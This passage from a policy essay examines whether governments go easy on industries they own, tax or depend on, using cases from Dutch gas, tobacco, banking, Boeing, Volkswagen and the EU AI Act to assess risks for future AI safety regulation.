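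Separation should thus be better at protecting information than at changing decisions. A safety agency with its own budget and the right to publish can stop officials from hiding bad news. An AI testing institute that could publish its findings but had no power over a model's release would be in roughly the same position as the Dutch inspectorate in January 2013.

The parliamentary committee tries to close this gap in its recommendations. It wants inspectors to be able to take a serious concern directly to parliament. They should also be able to explain their advice to the full cabinet if a minister does not respond adequately and the industry is "too big to fail". The cabinet could still reject the advice, but it would have to do so knowingly. The committee also argues against letting society become so dependent on one supplier that the state can't shut it down. This is good advice, but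 it comes too late for a country that already has such a supplier.

### Public owners as polluters and cigarette makers

Larger samples help show whether governments go easy on businesses they have a stake in. "When Governments Regulate Governments" (2016), by David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro, compared publicly and privately owned power plants and hospitals under the US Clean Air Act, and water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act. The publicly owned facilities broke the rules more often, and regulators were less likely to penalise them when they did. For example, public power plants and hospitals that violated the Clean Air Act were about 20% less likely to be fined than private ones.

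Konisky and Teodoro's study covers many ordinary facilities, most of which never had a disaster, so it avoids the main weakness of the case histories. But it is about ownership more than revenue. A town's water utility usually earns the town little, and the regulator is often a state agency that gets none of the money. Their explanation is that a public body can't simply raise prices or go out of business to comply, that it has political allies to appeal to, and that a fine only takes money from taxpayers. Those reasons would apply to an AI company that a government owned outright, but much less to one in which it held a small stake, as in some American proposals.

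Tobacco is a closer parallel, since states have owned cigarette companies for their revenue and the product kills a large share of its users. In China, the extreme case, the agency that regulates tobacco and the state company that makes nearly all the country's cigarettes are in practice one organisation. In 2023 it delivered about 1.5 trillion yuan in taxes and profits, equal to roughly 7% of the government's general revenue. China joined the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty in 2005 but still has no national law against smoking indoors in public places, and the tobacco agency took part in the body that was supposed to carry out the treaty. Japan, whose finance ministry holds about a third of Japan Tobacco, has also been slow to restrict smoking.

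Thailand complicates this pattern. Its government owns a cigarette monopoly, yet it banned tobacco advertising in 1992 and in 2019 became the first in Asia to require plain packaging. In a 2011 review, Anna Gilmore, Gary Fooks and Martin McKee also found that smoking tended to increase after governments sold their tobacco companies. The new owners marketed cigarettes more aggressively, distributed them better and lobbied hard against controls.

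State ownership therefore seems to have two opposite effects. It gives the government a reason to protect the industry, but it also removes a private owner who would fight regulation, and state monopolies have often been bad at selling. The second effect would help little with AI if a state bought into AI companies to win a race, because the state would then push them to be as good as possible.

### Cases that start with a disaster

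Groningen, Deepwater Horizon and Piper Alpha are famous because something went badly wrong, which makes it hard to learn from them how much revenue matters. Nearly every state with oil or gas collects money from it. If 95% do, we would expect 19 out of 20 disasters to happen in states that collect revenue, even if revenue had no effect on safety.

According to Carrigan, oil operations in American federal waters spilled about 121,000 barrels between 1975 and 2009, compared with more than 430,000 in the previous ten years. MMS had its three conflicting duties for most of this calmer period. The conflict may have made a disaster more likely, but decades passed without one. The spill record may also have made the bureau look more effective than it was, since drilling was moving into deeper and more dangerous water.

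Hindsight is also a problem for inquiries, which can pick out the warning that turned out to be right while warnings that came to nothing stay in the files. A minister who acted on every alarming report would shut down many safe activities. The Dutch emails and memos are valuable because they date from before anyone knew the outcome.

The Dutch inquiry comes close to offering the most useful comparison, which is between similar dangers that differ in how much money the state has at stake. Former heads of the inspectorate testified that if earthquakes as strong as Groningen's had occurred at one of the country's smaller gas fields, extraction there would have stopped immediately. The inspectorate could close gas fields for urgent safety reasons, but the ministry had excluded Groningen from that power. The country, the regulator and the type of hazard were the same, but Groningen was treated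 differently because of its size.

Size affected both the gas supply and the revenue, so the comparison can't fully separate their effects. The ministry justified the exception by citing the country's need for gas. That need is also a form of dependence, and a similar one could arise with AI if hospitals, banks and government offices came to rely on a few models that nobody could switch off.

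## How governments have treated banks thought too big to fail

A government can hesitate to punish a large bank, even one that pays little tax, because its collapse would hurt everyone who keeps money there or does business with it. Suppose a bank breaks the law and the fitting penalty has a one in ten chance of toppling it. If the collapse would cost the country $200 billion, the penalty's expected cost to the public is $20 billion, and the regulator may choose a milder one even if the bank hasn't lobbied for it. If the collapse would cost only $1 billion, the expected cost is $100 million, and the regulator has less reason to be lenient.

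People use "too big to fail" to make two different claims. One is that the state will rescue the firm after it fails, by lending to it, guaranteeing its debts or taking it over. The other is that the state is lenient with the firm beforehand, through weak rules or forbearance, which is a regulator's choice not to enforce a rule the firm has broken. A state can do either without the other. A government that expects to pay for a rescue has a good reason to be strict in advance, as Farhi and Tirole recommend, while one that would never pay might still be lenient because it fears the damage a failure would do. Leniency matters more for AI safety, since safety limits apply before anything has gone wrong.

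### Closing failing banks late

*Too Many to Fail?* (Brown and Dinç, 2011) provides some of the clearest statistical evidence of forbearance. It covers the ten largest commercial banks in each of 21 emerging-market countries from 1994 to 2000. Of 164 private banks, governments took over or closed 40, and other institutions bought 32. The 40 failed banks had lost an average of 1.9% of their assets a year, so many of them had probably been losing money for years before the government stepped in.

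Brown and Dinç found that a government's decision to take over or close a bank depended partly on the health of the country's other banks. They estimated the hazard rate, which is the chance that a government takes over or closes a bank at a given moment if the bank has survived until then. This rate was about 15 to 40% higher when the other banks were healthy (at the 75th percentile of the sample) than when they were weak (at the 25th). If a bank surrounded by weak banks had a 4% chance of a takeover or closure in a given year, a similar bank surrounded by healthy ones would have a 4.6 to 5.6% chance.

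A bad economy can't easily explain this, because it should lead to more closures when banks are weak, not fewer. The result also held after controlling for growth, inflation, loans from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and banking crises. A careful regulator might still wait, because closing one bank can bring down others that lent to it or frighten their depositors. The study found no sign of either motive, but it used yearly figures on lending between banks, which could miss the many loans that last only a night.

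The delay was longer for large banks and in countries with bigger budget deficits. Cleaning up a bank costs the government money immediately, so some governments were probably postponing the expense. Martynova, Perotti and Suarez (2022) similarly describe the supervisor as weighing the political and fiscal costs of acting early against the risk of wider financial distress later. Brown and Dinç could count only takeovers and closures, so some governments that seem to have done nothing may have made emergency loans or limited what a bank could do.

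If governments treat AI firms as they have treated banks, they will find it easier to stop one developer while the rest of the industry is doing well than to stop any developer during a slump. A state whose budget relies on the industry would also be short of money during that slump.

### What lenders and investors believe

Lenders charge a bank less interest if they expect the government to rescue it. On $1 trillion of debt, a discount of 0.2 percentage points is worth $2 billion a year. The IMF estimated in 2014 that this implicit subsidy to important banks in 2011–12 was as much as $70 billion in the United States and $300 billion in the euro area.

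These estimates depend heavily on the year and the method. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the American government for Congress, compared 42 statistical models. In all of them, larger banks borrowed more cheaply than smaller ones in 2008 and 2009, but in more than half, larger banks paid more to borrow from 2011 to 2013. This doesn't prove that lenders had stopped expecting rescues, because the discount also shrinks in calm years, when failure is unlikely and a guarantee is worth little.

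The Financial Stability Board (2021), which coordinates financial regulators from the large economies, concluded that reforms since 2008 had made the biggest banks more resilient and reduced both systemic risk and moral hazard, the temptation to take risks at someone else's expense. The reforms included more capital and new procedures for resolution, the orderly restructuring or winding-up of a failed bank. Few banks had gone through resolution, however, so the Board had to rely on indirect evidence. Hellwig (2021), in *Twelve Years after the Financial Crisis*, criticised a draft of the Board's evaluation for taking too narrow a view of equity, and argued that too big to fail "is still with us". The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, holds that the American reforms reduced the perception of too big to fail without ending it.

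When Credit Suisse collapsed in 2023, the Swiss government arranged and supported a takeover by UBS, the country's other global bank, instead of putting Credit Suisse through resolution. UBS (2026) cites independent analyses that resolution could have worked. If those analyses are right, the state chose a rescue when it had an alternative. That would fit the economist Edward Kane's view, as described by the research institute INET, that too big to fail is a policy choice rather than a policy failure.

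### HSBC and the threat of a conviction

In December 2012 HSBC, one of the world's largest banks, admitted to failures that had let drug traffickers launder at least $881 million through its American subsidiary. It paid about $1.9 billion and signed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors filed charges but agreed to drop them if the bank met its terms for five years. If convicted, HSBC could have lost its licence to operate in the United States.

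The following March the attorney general, Eric Holder, told a Senate committee that some institutions had become so large that it was difficult to prosecute them, because charges could have a "negative impact on the national economy, perhaps even the world economy". He took this back two months later and said that no bank was too big to jail. But in 2016 the Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee published internal records on HSBC. The staff reported that the Justice Department's money-laundering section had recommended prosecution, and that the department's leaders had overruled it out of concern for the financial system. Britain's finance minister had also raised this concern with American officials.

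This is unusually direct evidence about motive, though it comes from one case and a partisan report. It also concerns the form of the penalty. HSBC's size did not make it immune from punishment, since it paid a then-record sum and accepted an outside monitor. In 2014 Credit Suisse and the French bank BNP Paribas both pleaded guilty to American charges, and BNP Paribas paid nearly $9 billion. Both stayed in business because regulators let them keep their licences. Prosecutors seem to have avoided penalties that could destroy a large bank, but to have become willing to convict one once they knew it would survive.

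The Federal Reserve went further with Wells Fargo, whose staff had opened millions of accounts that customers never asked for. In February 2018 the Fed barred the bank from growing beyond about $1.95 trillion of assets until it fixed its controls, and kept the cap for more than seven years. The cap may be banking's closest equivalent to a limit on computing power for AI. It held back one of the largest American banks without endangering it, because Wells Fargo could keep its existing customers and loans. An AI developer that had borrowed on the promise of rapid growth would find such a cap much harder to bear.

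### Stricter rules for bigger banks

Being large does not always get a bank weaker rules. Since 2008, governments have agreed to require more capital from all banks, and an additional amount from those whose failure would do the most damage. Capital here means money from shareholders, which absorbs losses before any lender has to.

Switzerland is a hard test because UBS's balance sheet is considerably larger than the country's annual GDP, and no other Swiss bank is big enough to take it over. The current dispute is about UBS's foreign subsidiaries, which the Swiss parent bank owns and funds partly with borrowed money. Current law requires the parent bank to cover 45% of their value with common equity tier 1 (CET1), the safest kind of capital.

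If the parent has to write down its subsidiaries by $10 billion, it loses $10 billion of capital, but the capital it must hold against them falls by only $4.5 billion. The other $5.5 billion comes out of the capital that protects the rest of the parent's business. A 90% requirement would reduce this gap to $1 billion, and full backing would eliminate it. The government argues that the gap made it hard for Credit Suisse to sell its foreign businesses and recover without help.

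| Date | Who | CET1 required against foreign subsidiaries | Estimated extra capital for UBS |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The government's bill | 100% | $20 billion (government), $22 billion (UBS) |
| 31 August 2026 | Upper-house committee | 50%, with bonds allowed for the rest | $13 billion, which could all be bonds (UBS) |
| 23 September 2026 | Upper house, by 29 votes to 16 | 90% | about $16 billion (UBS) |
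| 24 November 2026 | Lower-house committee, by 13 votes to 12 | 90% | about $16 billion (UBS) |

The bill announced in the Federal Council's *Too-big-to-fail regulations* (2026) would give UBS a seven-year transition. The government had already made other concessions after a consultation, including dropping a plan to require full backing for software and deferred tax assets. It also rejected a stricter proposal, to split off UBS's American business, as disproportionate. FINMA (2026), the financial supervisor, wanted parliament to adopt the bill in full. According to Swissinfo, the Swiss National Bank said that UBS already had enough capital to comply and could keep paying its shareholders during the transition.

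UBS objected that full backing would insure against an unrealistic case in which every foreign subsidiary lost all its value at once. It preferred the August plan, which allowed it to use additional tier 1 (AT1) bonds, debt that can absorb losses in a crisis. UBS (2026) still complained that the plan would tighten capital rules substantially. It calculated that its parent bank would need around $30 billion more capital than before it bought Credit Suisse, about half of it under rules already in force. Its chief executive, Sergio Ermotti, called the use of AT1 bonds "bearable", according to Swissinfo's *Grudging UBS support for capital compromise before vote* (2026).

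Two days later the upper house chose 90% instead, which *UBS-Niederlage in Kapitalstreit in Schweizer Parlament* (trend.at, 2026) describes as a defeat for the bank. When the lower-house committee backed the same figure in November, UBS called it "a further excessive tightening" (UBS, *Banking stability in Switzerland*, 2026). *Bakslag för UBS* (Colliander, 2026) reports that the bank had discussed moving its headquarters abroad, for example by merging with a foreign bank, and that one American shareholder, Artisan Partners, had publicly urged it to move. *‘Switzerland has spoken’. Will UBS leave?* (Foy, 2026) lists other options, including retaining billions of dollars more capital or shrinking the international business. In November Reuters reported that UBS was close to giving up the fight.

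The full lower house was due to vote in December 2026. If it chooses a figure other than 90%, the bill returns to the upper house and the decision is delayed until 2027. A sizeable minority of the committee wanted 80%, so the bank may still win a concession. The Social Democrats have hinted that they could call a referendum if parliament softens the rules.

UBS's size and its threat to leave have probably helped lower the requirement from 100% to 90%. But even the mildest of these plans would make the bank hold more capital than it does under current law. One reason is that UBS's size also makes the rule more valuable, because Switzerland would bear much of the cost if the bank failed and a Swiss rule can directly reduce the chance of that. Another is that the Swiss had just watched a big bank collapse.

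When an AI developer threatens to leave, a government that fears an AI disaster has less reason to let it go than it would have with a bank. If UBS moved abroad, Switzerland would lose jobs and taxes, but much of the cost of a future rescue would fall on another state. An AI developer that moved abroad to escape a safety limit would also deprive its home country of income, but that country would remain exposed to any disaster the developer caused.

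### OpenAI and the backstop

In early November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, raised the possibility of a federal "backstop" in an interview with the Wall Street Journal. People took her to mean that the government might cover some of the risk of the company's enormous spending on data centres. Trump's adviser David Sacks replied that there would be no federal bailout, and argued that if one leading American developer failed, others would take its place. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025) quotes unnamed officials who said the idea was not being considered.

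Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, denied wanting a guarantee. "If we screw up and can't fix it, we should fail," he wrote, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI isn't too big to fail. It's bigger*. These statements were easy to make when the company had no trouble raising money. Governments have also promised not to rescue banks, and lenders have often doubted them.

Jason Furman, who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, argues that AI firms are not banks. The policy analyst Anton Leicht largely agrees that a rescue is unlikely. He points out in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* that the American government saved the carmakers in 2008–09 because they employed many people in a politically important state, and Lockheed in 1971 because the armed forces needed it. OpenAI employs comparatively few people, most of them in California. It could claim strategic value, but a crash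 would make people doubt that AI was worth so much. Others could reuse its data centres, and rescuing an unpopular industry would be unpopular.

Leicht's main point is that OpenAI can gain from looking too big to fail even if the government never rescues it. AI companies want many things from the government, such as quick permits for data centres and favourable copyright rules. A president thinking of withdrawing that support would have to consider a stock-market crash, and each new deal with a big company or a foreign government gives someone else a reason to argue for OpenAI. Because this argument is about leniency, it would hold even if Furman is entirely right about rescues. It is plausible, but Leicht offers no case comparable to HSBC in which an official dropped a safety rule for this reason.

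### How AI firms differ from banks

Banks are dangerous to close because they run on borrowed money. Even the surviving banks in Brown and Dinç's sample had equity worth only 9.3% of their assets, so a one-tenth fall in the value of their assets would have wiped out their equity. The largest investors in AI, such as Microsoft and Alphabet, earn huge profits from other businesses and could write off a failed data centre. Developers that spend more than they earn are more vulnerable, as are the companies that borrow to build data centres for them and those companies' lenders. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, noted in January 2026 that AI investment was relying less on companies' own cash and more on debt, including loans from private credit funds.

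Some of these loans use Nvidia's chips as collateral. A lender that advances $70 against chips worth $100 is safe as long as it can sell them for $70. But if the borrower defaults because demand for AI has collapsed, the chips may fetch only $40, and the lender loses $30. Daleep Singh, an economist at the asset manager PGIM and a former national security official, described this danger to Axios. He thinks a failure at OpenAI could stop as much as half of the investment that was lifting American growth, because Microsoft and Meta would no longer feel they had to keep up. He still doesn't expect the government to step in.

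Sacks's argument that other developers could take over is strong for customers but weaker for suppliers. A company that loses access to one model can usually switch to another, though a hospital that has built its records system around a model would need longer. If OpenAI cancels an order for servers, no rival has to buy them instead, and according to Singh, rivals would also order less. Samsung and SK hynix would then lose sales even if every ChatGPT user quickly switched to another chatbot.

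Trouble in the AI industry should also spread more slowly than in banking. In March 2023 depositors at Silicon Valley Bank in California withdrew $42 billion in a single day. A lender to a data centre generally can't demand its money before the loan falls due unless the borrower breaks the terms. Share prices can fall within minutes, and Axios reports that the mere suggestion of delays at data centres Oracle was building for OpenAI moved technology stocks. But a fall in share prices is not a run, and a government would probably have weeks or months to decide how to respond to defaults, whereas bank regulators often have only a weekend.

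A single AI developer therefore looks less like a bank that the state must rescue than its size suggests. The industry is closer to the weak banking systems that Brown and Dinç describe, because the same fall in confidence would hit developers, their builders and their lenders together. The damage would depend on how much of the debt banks, pension funds and insurers hold, and private loans are hard for outsiders to trace.

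### Would a safety halt count as a failure?

A government that ordered one developer to withdraw a dangerous model would hurt that company and help its competitors. The withdrawal would have little effect on the economy as a whole, so fear of a crash would be a poor excuse for not acting. A halt on all developers would be different, because nobody would be left to take over the orders for new chips.

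Even so, a halt to the training of new models would not stop companies from selling the ones they have. It could still bankrupt them, depending on what they had promised to pay. A hypothetical developer might earn $30 billion a year, spend $15 billion on running its models and owe $25 billion a year for data centres it ordered in the expectation of growth. Investors cover the $10 billion gap because they believe in that growth. After a halt they would stop, and the company couldn't pay its bills even though its product still sold. By December 2025, OpenAI had promised to spend more than $1 trillion, according to Axios, so the example is plausible.

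The developer might survive if its suppliers agreed to take less, and they would have reason to, since a bankrupt customer could pay them even less. Leicht notes that much of the planned spending is for data centres that haven't been built yet. Cancelling those destroys expected profits but few real assets. A halt on using existing models would do far more damage, because the developer's income would stop as well and every business that relied on the models would suffer at once.

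A halt also differs from a bank failure in who causes the loss. When a regulator closes an insolvent bank, the money is already gone and the government decides who bears the loss. A safety halt would impose losses on companies that were solvent the day before, to prevent a disaster that might never have happened, and voters would know whom to blame. This should make ministers more reluctant to act than bank regulators are. But ministers could choose the date and prepare for it, by limiting what banks lend to the industry or by phasing in a cap. Switzerland plans to phase in UBS's new capital requirements over seven years, though an urgent danger would not allow that long.

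Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, argued in 2026 for nationalising AI labs that fail. The owners could then lose their money while the models kept running, so a threat of bankruptcy would do less to deter a government from imposing limits. Bank regulators have often done something similar. In 34 of the 40 interventions that Brown and Dinç counted, the government took over the bank and continued to operate it.

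But public ownership could make a later shutdown harder. No government-owned bank in the study's sample ever lost its licence, and American regulators have been less likely to fine public power plants than private ones. If a state took over a failed AI lab to keep its models running, a later shutdown would depend on the state's willingness to switch off its own models.

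## How governments have treated national champions

In November 2023 the French government opposed binding rules for companies that build general-purpose AI models. France's leading developer, Mistral, was seven months old and employed fewer than fifty people. The government seems to have been protecting what Mistral might become. It can't have been protecting income it already had, because Mistral's collapse would have had almost no effect on French exports, tax revenue or banks.

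European governments have long promoted national champions, and increasingly since the 1960s, according to Hayward's *Industrial Enterprise and European Integration*. *Big Business and the State* (1974), by the economist Raymond Vernon, studied the practice when Western European governments were building up large domestic companies in industries that American firms led. France set up a national computer company in 1966, after General Electric took control of Bull, the country's main computer maker. The new company never seriously threatened IBM, and about ten years later it merged with Honeywell's French business.

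A champion's value to a government is mostly a guess about the future. Suppose a start-up is worth €2 billion and ministers think it has a 5% chance of becoming a €500 billion company. They would value that chance at €25 billion. If a safety rule lowered the chance to 4%, they would see that as a loss of €5 billion, more than twice what the company is worth today. Nobody can check the 5% figure, and the company has an incentive to encourage a high guess.

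Governments protect national champions mainly because they fear that a foreign rival will win, whereas they protect too-big-to-fail banks because they fear a collapse. They are therefore likely to object much more to rules that exempt the rival than to rules that bind everyone. Some champions, including Boeing, Volkswagen and ASML, which the Dutch government has defended, are also so big that their failure would hurt the economy. In those cases it is hard to tell how much of a government's support comes from hope for the company and how much from economic dependence on it.

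### Fines for foreign and domestic companies

If governments favour their own companies, we would expect them to punish foreign ones more harshly for the same offence. Garrett (2011), in *Globalized Corporate Prosecutions*, collected 1,011 federal convictions of companies in the United States between 2001 and 2010. Fines averaged $38.1 million for the 142 foreign companies and $7.5 million for the domestic ones. In a regression that controlled for the type of crime and whether a company was publicly traded, foreign companies' fines were 22 times as large as domestic companies' fines, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12 to 41.

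That multiple is probably far too high. The regression uses the logarithm of the fine plus one dollar, so going from no fine to $1 million counts as a millionfold increase, while going from $1 million to $10 million counts as tenfold. Many convicted domestic companies are tiny or already defunct and pay nothing, which inflates the result.

Woll (2022), in *Corporate Prosecutions*, deals with this problem by estimating first whether a company pays a fine, then how much. In data up to 2020, being foreign raised the probability of a fine by 14.8 percentage points, and foreign companies that paid a fine paid 6.6 times as much as domestic ones. Woll also reports that the multiple from Garrett's simpler method rose from 7 to 28 in ten years, but Garrett's table gives the earlier figure as 22, so the increase was much smaller.

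Neither study claims to show discrimination. Investigating a crime abroad is expensive, so prosecutors might pursue foreign companies only when the offence is serious. Both regressions also omit the companies' revenue.

Garrett's figures on settlements allow a fairer comparison, because about two thirds of both the foreign and the domestic companies were publicly traded. Prosecutors reached deferred prosecution or similar agreements with 185 companies, 33 of them foreign. The foreign companies' fines averaged $26.4 million, and the overall average of $24.2 million implies about $23.7 million for the domestic ones. The gap almost disappears when the two groups contain similar proportions of large companies. The crimes may still differ, though, and a few huge fines can shift an average based on only 33 companies.

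*Severity of US sanctions against foreign firms*, a study of American foreign-bribery cases from 1978 to 2019, controlled for other influences on the penalty and still found that foreign companies paid more than American ones. Some home bias seems likely, but its size is very uncertain. The data also can't show how the United States treats its national champions, because most of the American companies in the data are small and obscure.

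### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Boeing designed the 737 MAX under heavy pressure to compete with a new Airbus model, the A320neo. Its MCAS software could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor, and most pilots did not know the software existed. Faulty readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

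The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX as safe. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Transportation Committee, attributes the FAA's weak oversight to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises. The FAA had delegated much of the certification to Boeing employees who acted on its behalf. In several cases, FAA managers also sided with Boeing against their own experts.

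One of these cases involved an earlier Boeing plane, the 787. A former FAA engineer said that a colleague had proposed a steel container for the plane's lithium batteries in case they caught fire, but that managers left the decision to Boeing's delegated staff, who chose not to use one. After two battery incidents in January 2013, the FAA grounded the plane and then required the container. In a draft internal survey from 2020, 49% of the FAA safety staff who responded did not believe that the agency would address safety concerns.

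This is good evidence that managers favoured Boeing, but it doesn't show why. The committee cites no official who wanted to protect American exports or beat Airbus. The failure was also partly due to ignorance, because Boeing did not properly tell the FAA office that supervised it about a major redesign of MCAS in 2016, and FAA test pilots who knew of the change did not pass it on.

Regulators can be compared more directly by when they grounded the 737 MAX. By 12 March 2019, two days after the second crash, China, Britain, France, Germany, Australia and others had done so. The FAA said that evening that it had no basis for grounding the plane, then grounded it the next afternoon. Its safety chief, Ali Bahrami, told the committee that the agency had lacked data until that morning, when Boeing showed him that the two flights had followed similar paths and that a part from the wreckage pointed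 to MCAS.

Bahrami's explanation may be true, but the foreign regulators had no better data and acted anyway. A mistaken grounding would have cost their countries less, since the manufacturer was American. France and Germany are home to much of Airbus, and China was developing a competing plane. Economic interest may have made foreign regulators too quick to act, just as it may have made the FAA too slow, though in this case the foreign regulators were right.

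According to the House Transportation Committee's *Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Statements on DOT Inspector General's Second Report* (2021), the FAA grounded Boeing's 737 MAX for 20 months, and Congress passed a bipartisan reform of certification. But staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, under a Republican chairman, found that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reactions while the agency was deciding whether the plane could fly again.

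In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight, killing nobody. The FAA capped Boeing's production of the plane at 38 a month and did not raise the cap until October 2025. The United States limited the output of one of its largest exporters for almost two years, though two earlier MAX crashes had probably made leniency much harder to defend.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen installed software in about 11 million diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and reduce pollution during them. On the road, the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides than the law allowed. The German transport authority had approved many of these models. Researchers at West Virginia University measured the excess in 2014, and US federal and Californian regulators pressed Volkswagen until it admitted the fraud in September 2015.

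A European Parliament inquiry reported in 2017 that authorities in the EU had not searched for software that cheated emissions tests before the Volkswagen scandal broke in 2015, although the European Commission's own scientists had found years earlier that diesel cars polluted much more on the road than in tests. In Germany, the governing parties, which held a majority on a parliamentary inquiry, concluded that the government had not known of the fraud, while opposition members blamed it for failing to look. Looking would have been especially awkward for Lower Saxony, which holds 20% of Volkswagen's votes and whose premier sits on the company's supervisory board.

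After the Americans exposed Volkswagen's fraud, the German authority ordered a compulsory recall of 2.4 million cars, which was stricter than the voluntary recall the company had offered. But it imposed no fine, and in December 2016 the European Commission began legal proceedings against Germany and three other countries for failing to penalise the company.

Volkswagen paid $4.3 billion in American criminal and civil penalties for about 590,000 cars, or roughly $7,300 per car. In 2018 prosecutors in Lower Saxony fined it €1 billion over 10.7 million cars worldwide, or about €93 per car. Favouritism alone doesn't explain the difference, because German law limited the punitive part of that fine to €5 million, and the rest was an estimate of the company's gains. Garrett notes that most European countries don't hold companies criminally liable in general. Keeping penalties this low is still a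 political choice, even if Germany didn't make it for Volkswagen.

American prosecutors were more lenient with General Motors, which the government had rescued in 2009, than with Volkswagen. In September 2015 GM paid $900 million under a deferred prosecution agreement for hiding a faulty ignition switch linked to 124 deaths. The cases are not equivalent, because Volkswagen had cheated deliberately and then lied to regulators for more than a year. But each company's own government was more lenient or slower to act, and Boeing's case is similar.

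### What France, Germany and Italy wanted from the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act began in 2021 as a law about uses of AI. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed adding binding duties for foundation models, the large models on which other companies build their products. Member states seemed ready to accept some version of this until a meeting on 9 November, when several spoke against regulating these models at all. Taylor Wessing (2023), a law firm, describes a sudden reversal by Germany, France and Italy under pressure from their own AI companies. It says Parliament's side reportedly ended the meeting two hours early.

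The most influential companies were Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha. The German government enthusiastically supported Aleph Alpha, which had money from SAP and Bosch, according to Fortune (2023). Cédric O, a cofounder of Mistral and a former digital minister close to President Macron, led Mistral's lobbying. France's public investment bank had also put money into the company.

France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper calling for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", as quoted in Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). The codes would bind only the companies that signed them, according to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reported that there would be no sanctions at first. Developers would have to publish a model card,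 which explains how the model works and what it can do. Verfassungsblog (2023) reports that AI experts protested in a letter to the German government on 28 November.

Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, and the EU adopted the law the following year.

| Subject | The three governments' proposal, November 2023 | The AI Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Codes of conduct, binding on companies that sign | Legal duties for all providers of general-purpose models |
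| Documentation | A model card | Technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data |
| Severe risks | No statutory duties | Testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports for models with "systemic risk" |
| Penalties | None at first | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

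The three governments lost on the main question, but the final text was less demanding of their companies than this comparison suggests. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk only if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and neither Mistral nor Aleph Alpha was known to have trained such a model by then. Open models are exempt from some of the documentation duties, and companies can follow a code of practice to show that they comply.

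Their proposal would have left statutory duties only on companies that use the models for risky purposes. In Fortune's example, the law would have covered the ChatGPT app but not GPT-4, the model behind it. This resembles the adapter-only standard that can backfire in the model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari. The governments argued that the danger depends on the use and that rules for such a new technology would soon be out of date. They may well have believed this, but the timing of the U-turn and the companies' access to ministers strongly suggest that hopes for Mistral and Aleph Alpha also played a part.

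Those hopes also proved unreliable. In February 2024, weeks after the member states had approved the final text, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which annoyed legislators who had heard it argue for European independence. By September Aleph Alpha had stopped competing to build the largest models, so if the governments had won, they would have weakened the law for years to protect a business it gave up within ten months.

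### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The AI Act came under pressure again before most of it applied. In July 2025 a group of companies called the EU AI Champions Initiative, whose signatories included Mistral, Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause in the duties for general-purpose models and high-risk systems. The Commission refused at first, but in November it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes the package as an attempt to cut companies' compliance costs.

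The EU adopted the AI part of the package in mid-2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) notes the talk of protecting Europe's competitiveness but considers the changes mostly cosmetic. She thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the delay only gives Brussels more time.

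Missing technical standards are the main alternative explanation for the delay. A company that follows an official standard can presume it complies with the Act. Without one, it has to work out for itself what the law requires. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed their deadline of April 2025 and then a second in August. They published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026. Even a government with no national champions might have delayed the duties under these conditions.

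But the lack of standards did not force a delay. The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and enforcement began a year later, although the Commission has not requested standards for those models and a code of practice serves in their place. A similar code would have been harder to write for high-risk systems, which involve thousands of companies in very different industries, so the lack of standards is still a fairly strong explanation for the delay there.

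The delays also don't fit the idea that the EU was protecting its model developers. Mistral and its allies asked the EU to pause its duties on both models and risky uses, but it left the duties on models in place. In 2023 the three governments had wanted to regulate uses instead of models, but by late 2026 the EU was enforcing its rules on models while most of its rules on risky uses were still delayed. The delay mainly helped companies that put AI into products and services, including the big manufacturers on which Germany depends much more than on any AI developer. Pressure from the United States, which had threatened tariffs over European digital rules, may also have contributed to the delay.

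Although the Omnibus weakened some rules, it also added new prohibitions, which took effect on 2 December 2026. The duties it postponed remain in law, though a second postponement would make the first look more like a retreat.

### China and its technology companies

China seems to contradict the idea that states protect their champions. In 2017 its science ministry named Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu to a "national team" for AI. In 2020 the government began a campaign against its large internet companies, including two of the three.

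On 24 October 2020 Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Ten days later the authorities stopped the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's finance affiliate, which would have raised more than $34 billion. In 2021 they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) for abusing its market power, removed the ride-hailing company Didi from app stores days after it had listed in New York, and banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects. By late 2022 Alibaba's shares had lost about four fifths of their value, and Chinese technology companies had lost more than $1 trillion in market value.

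The Chinese government acted partly because Ant was arranging huge numbers of loans while keeping little of the risk, and because Alibaba had forced merchants to sell only through its platform. Regulators elsewhere had similar complaints about their own technology companies. But the speed of the response to Jack Ma's speech suggests that the leadership also saw private companies with this much money, data and public influence as a threat to its authority.

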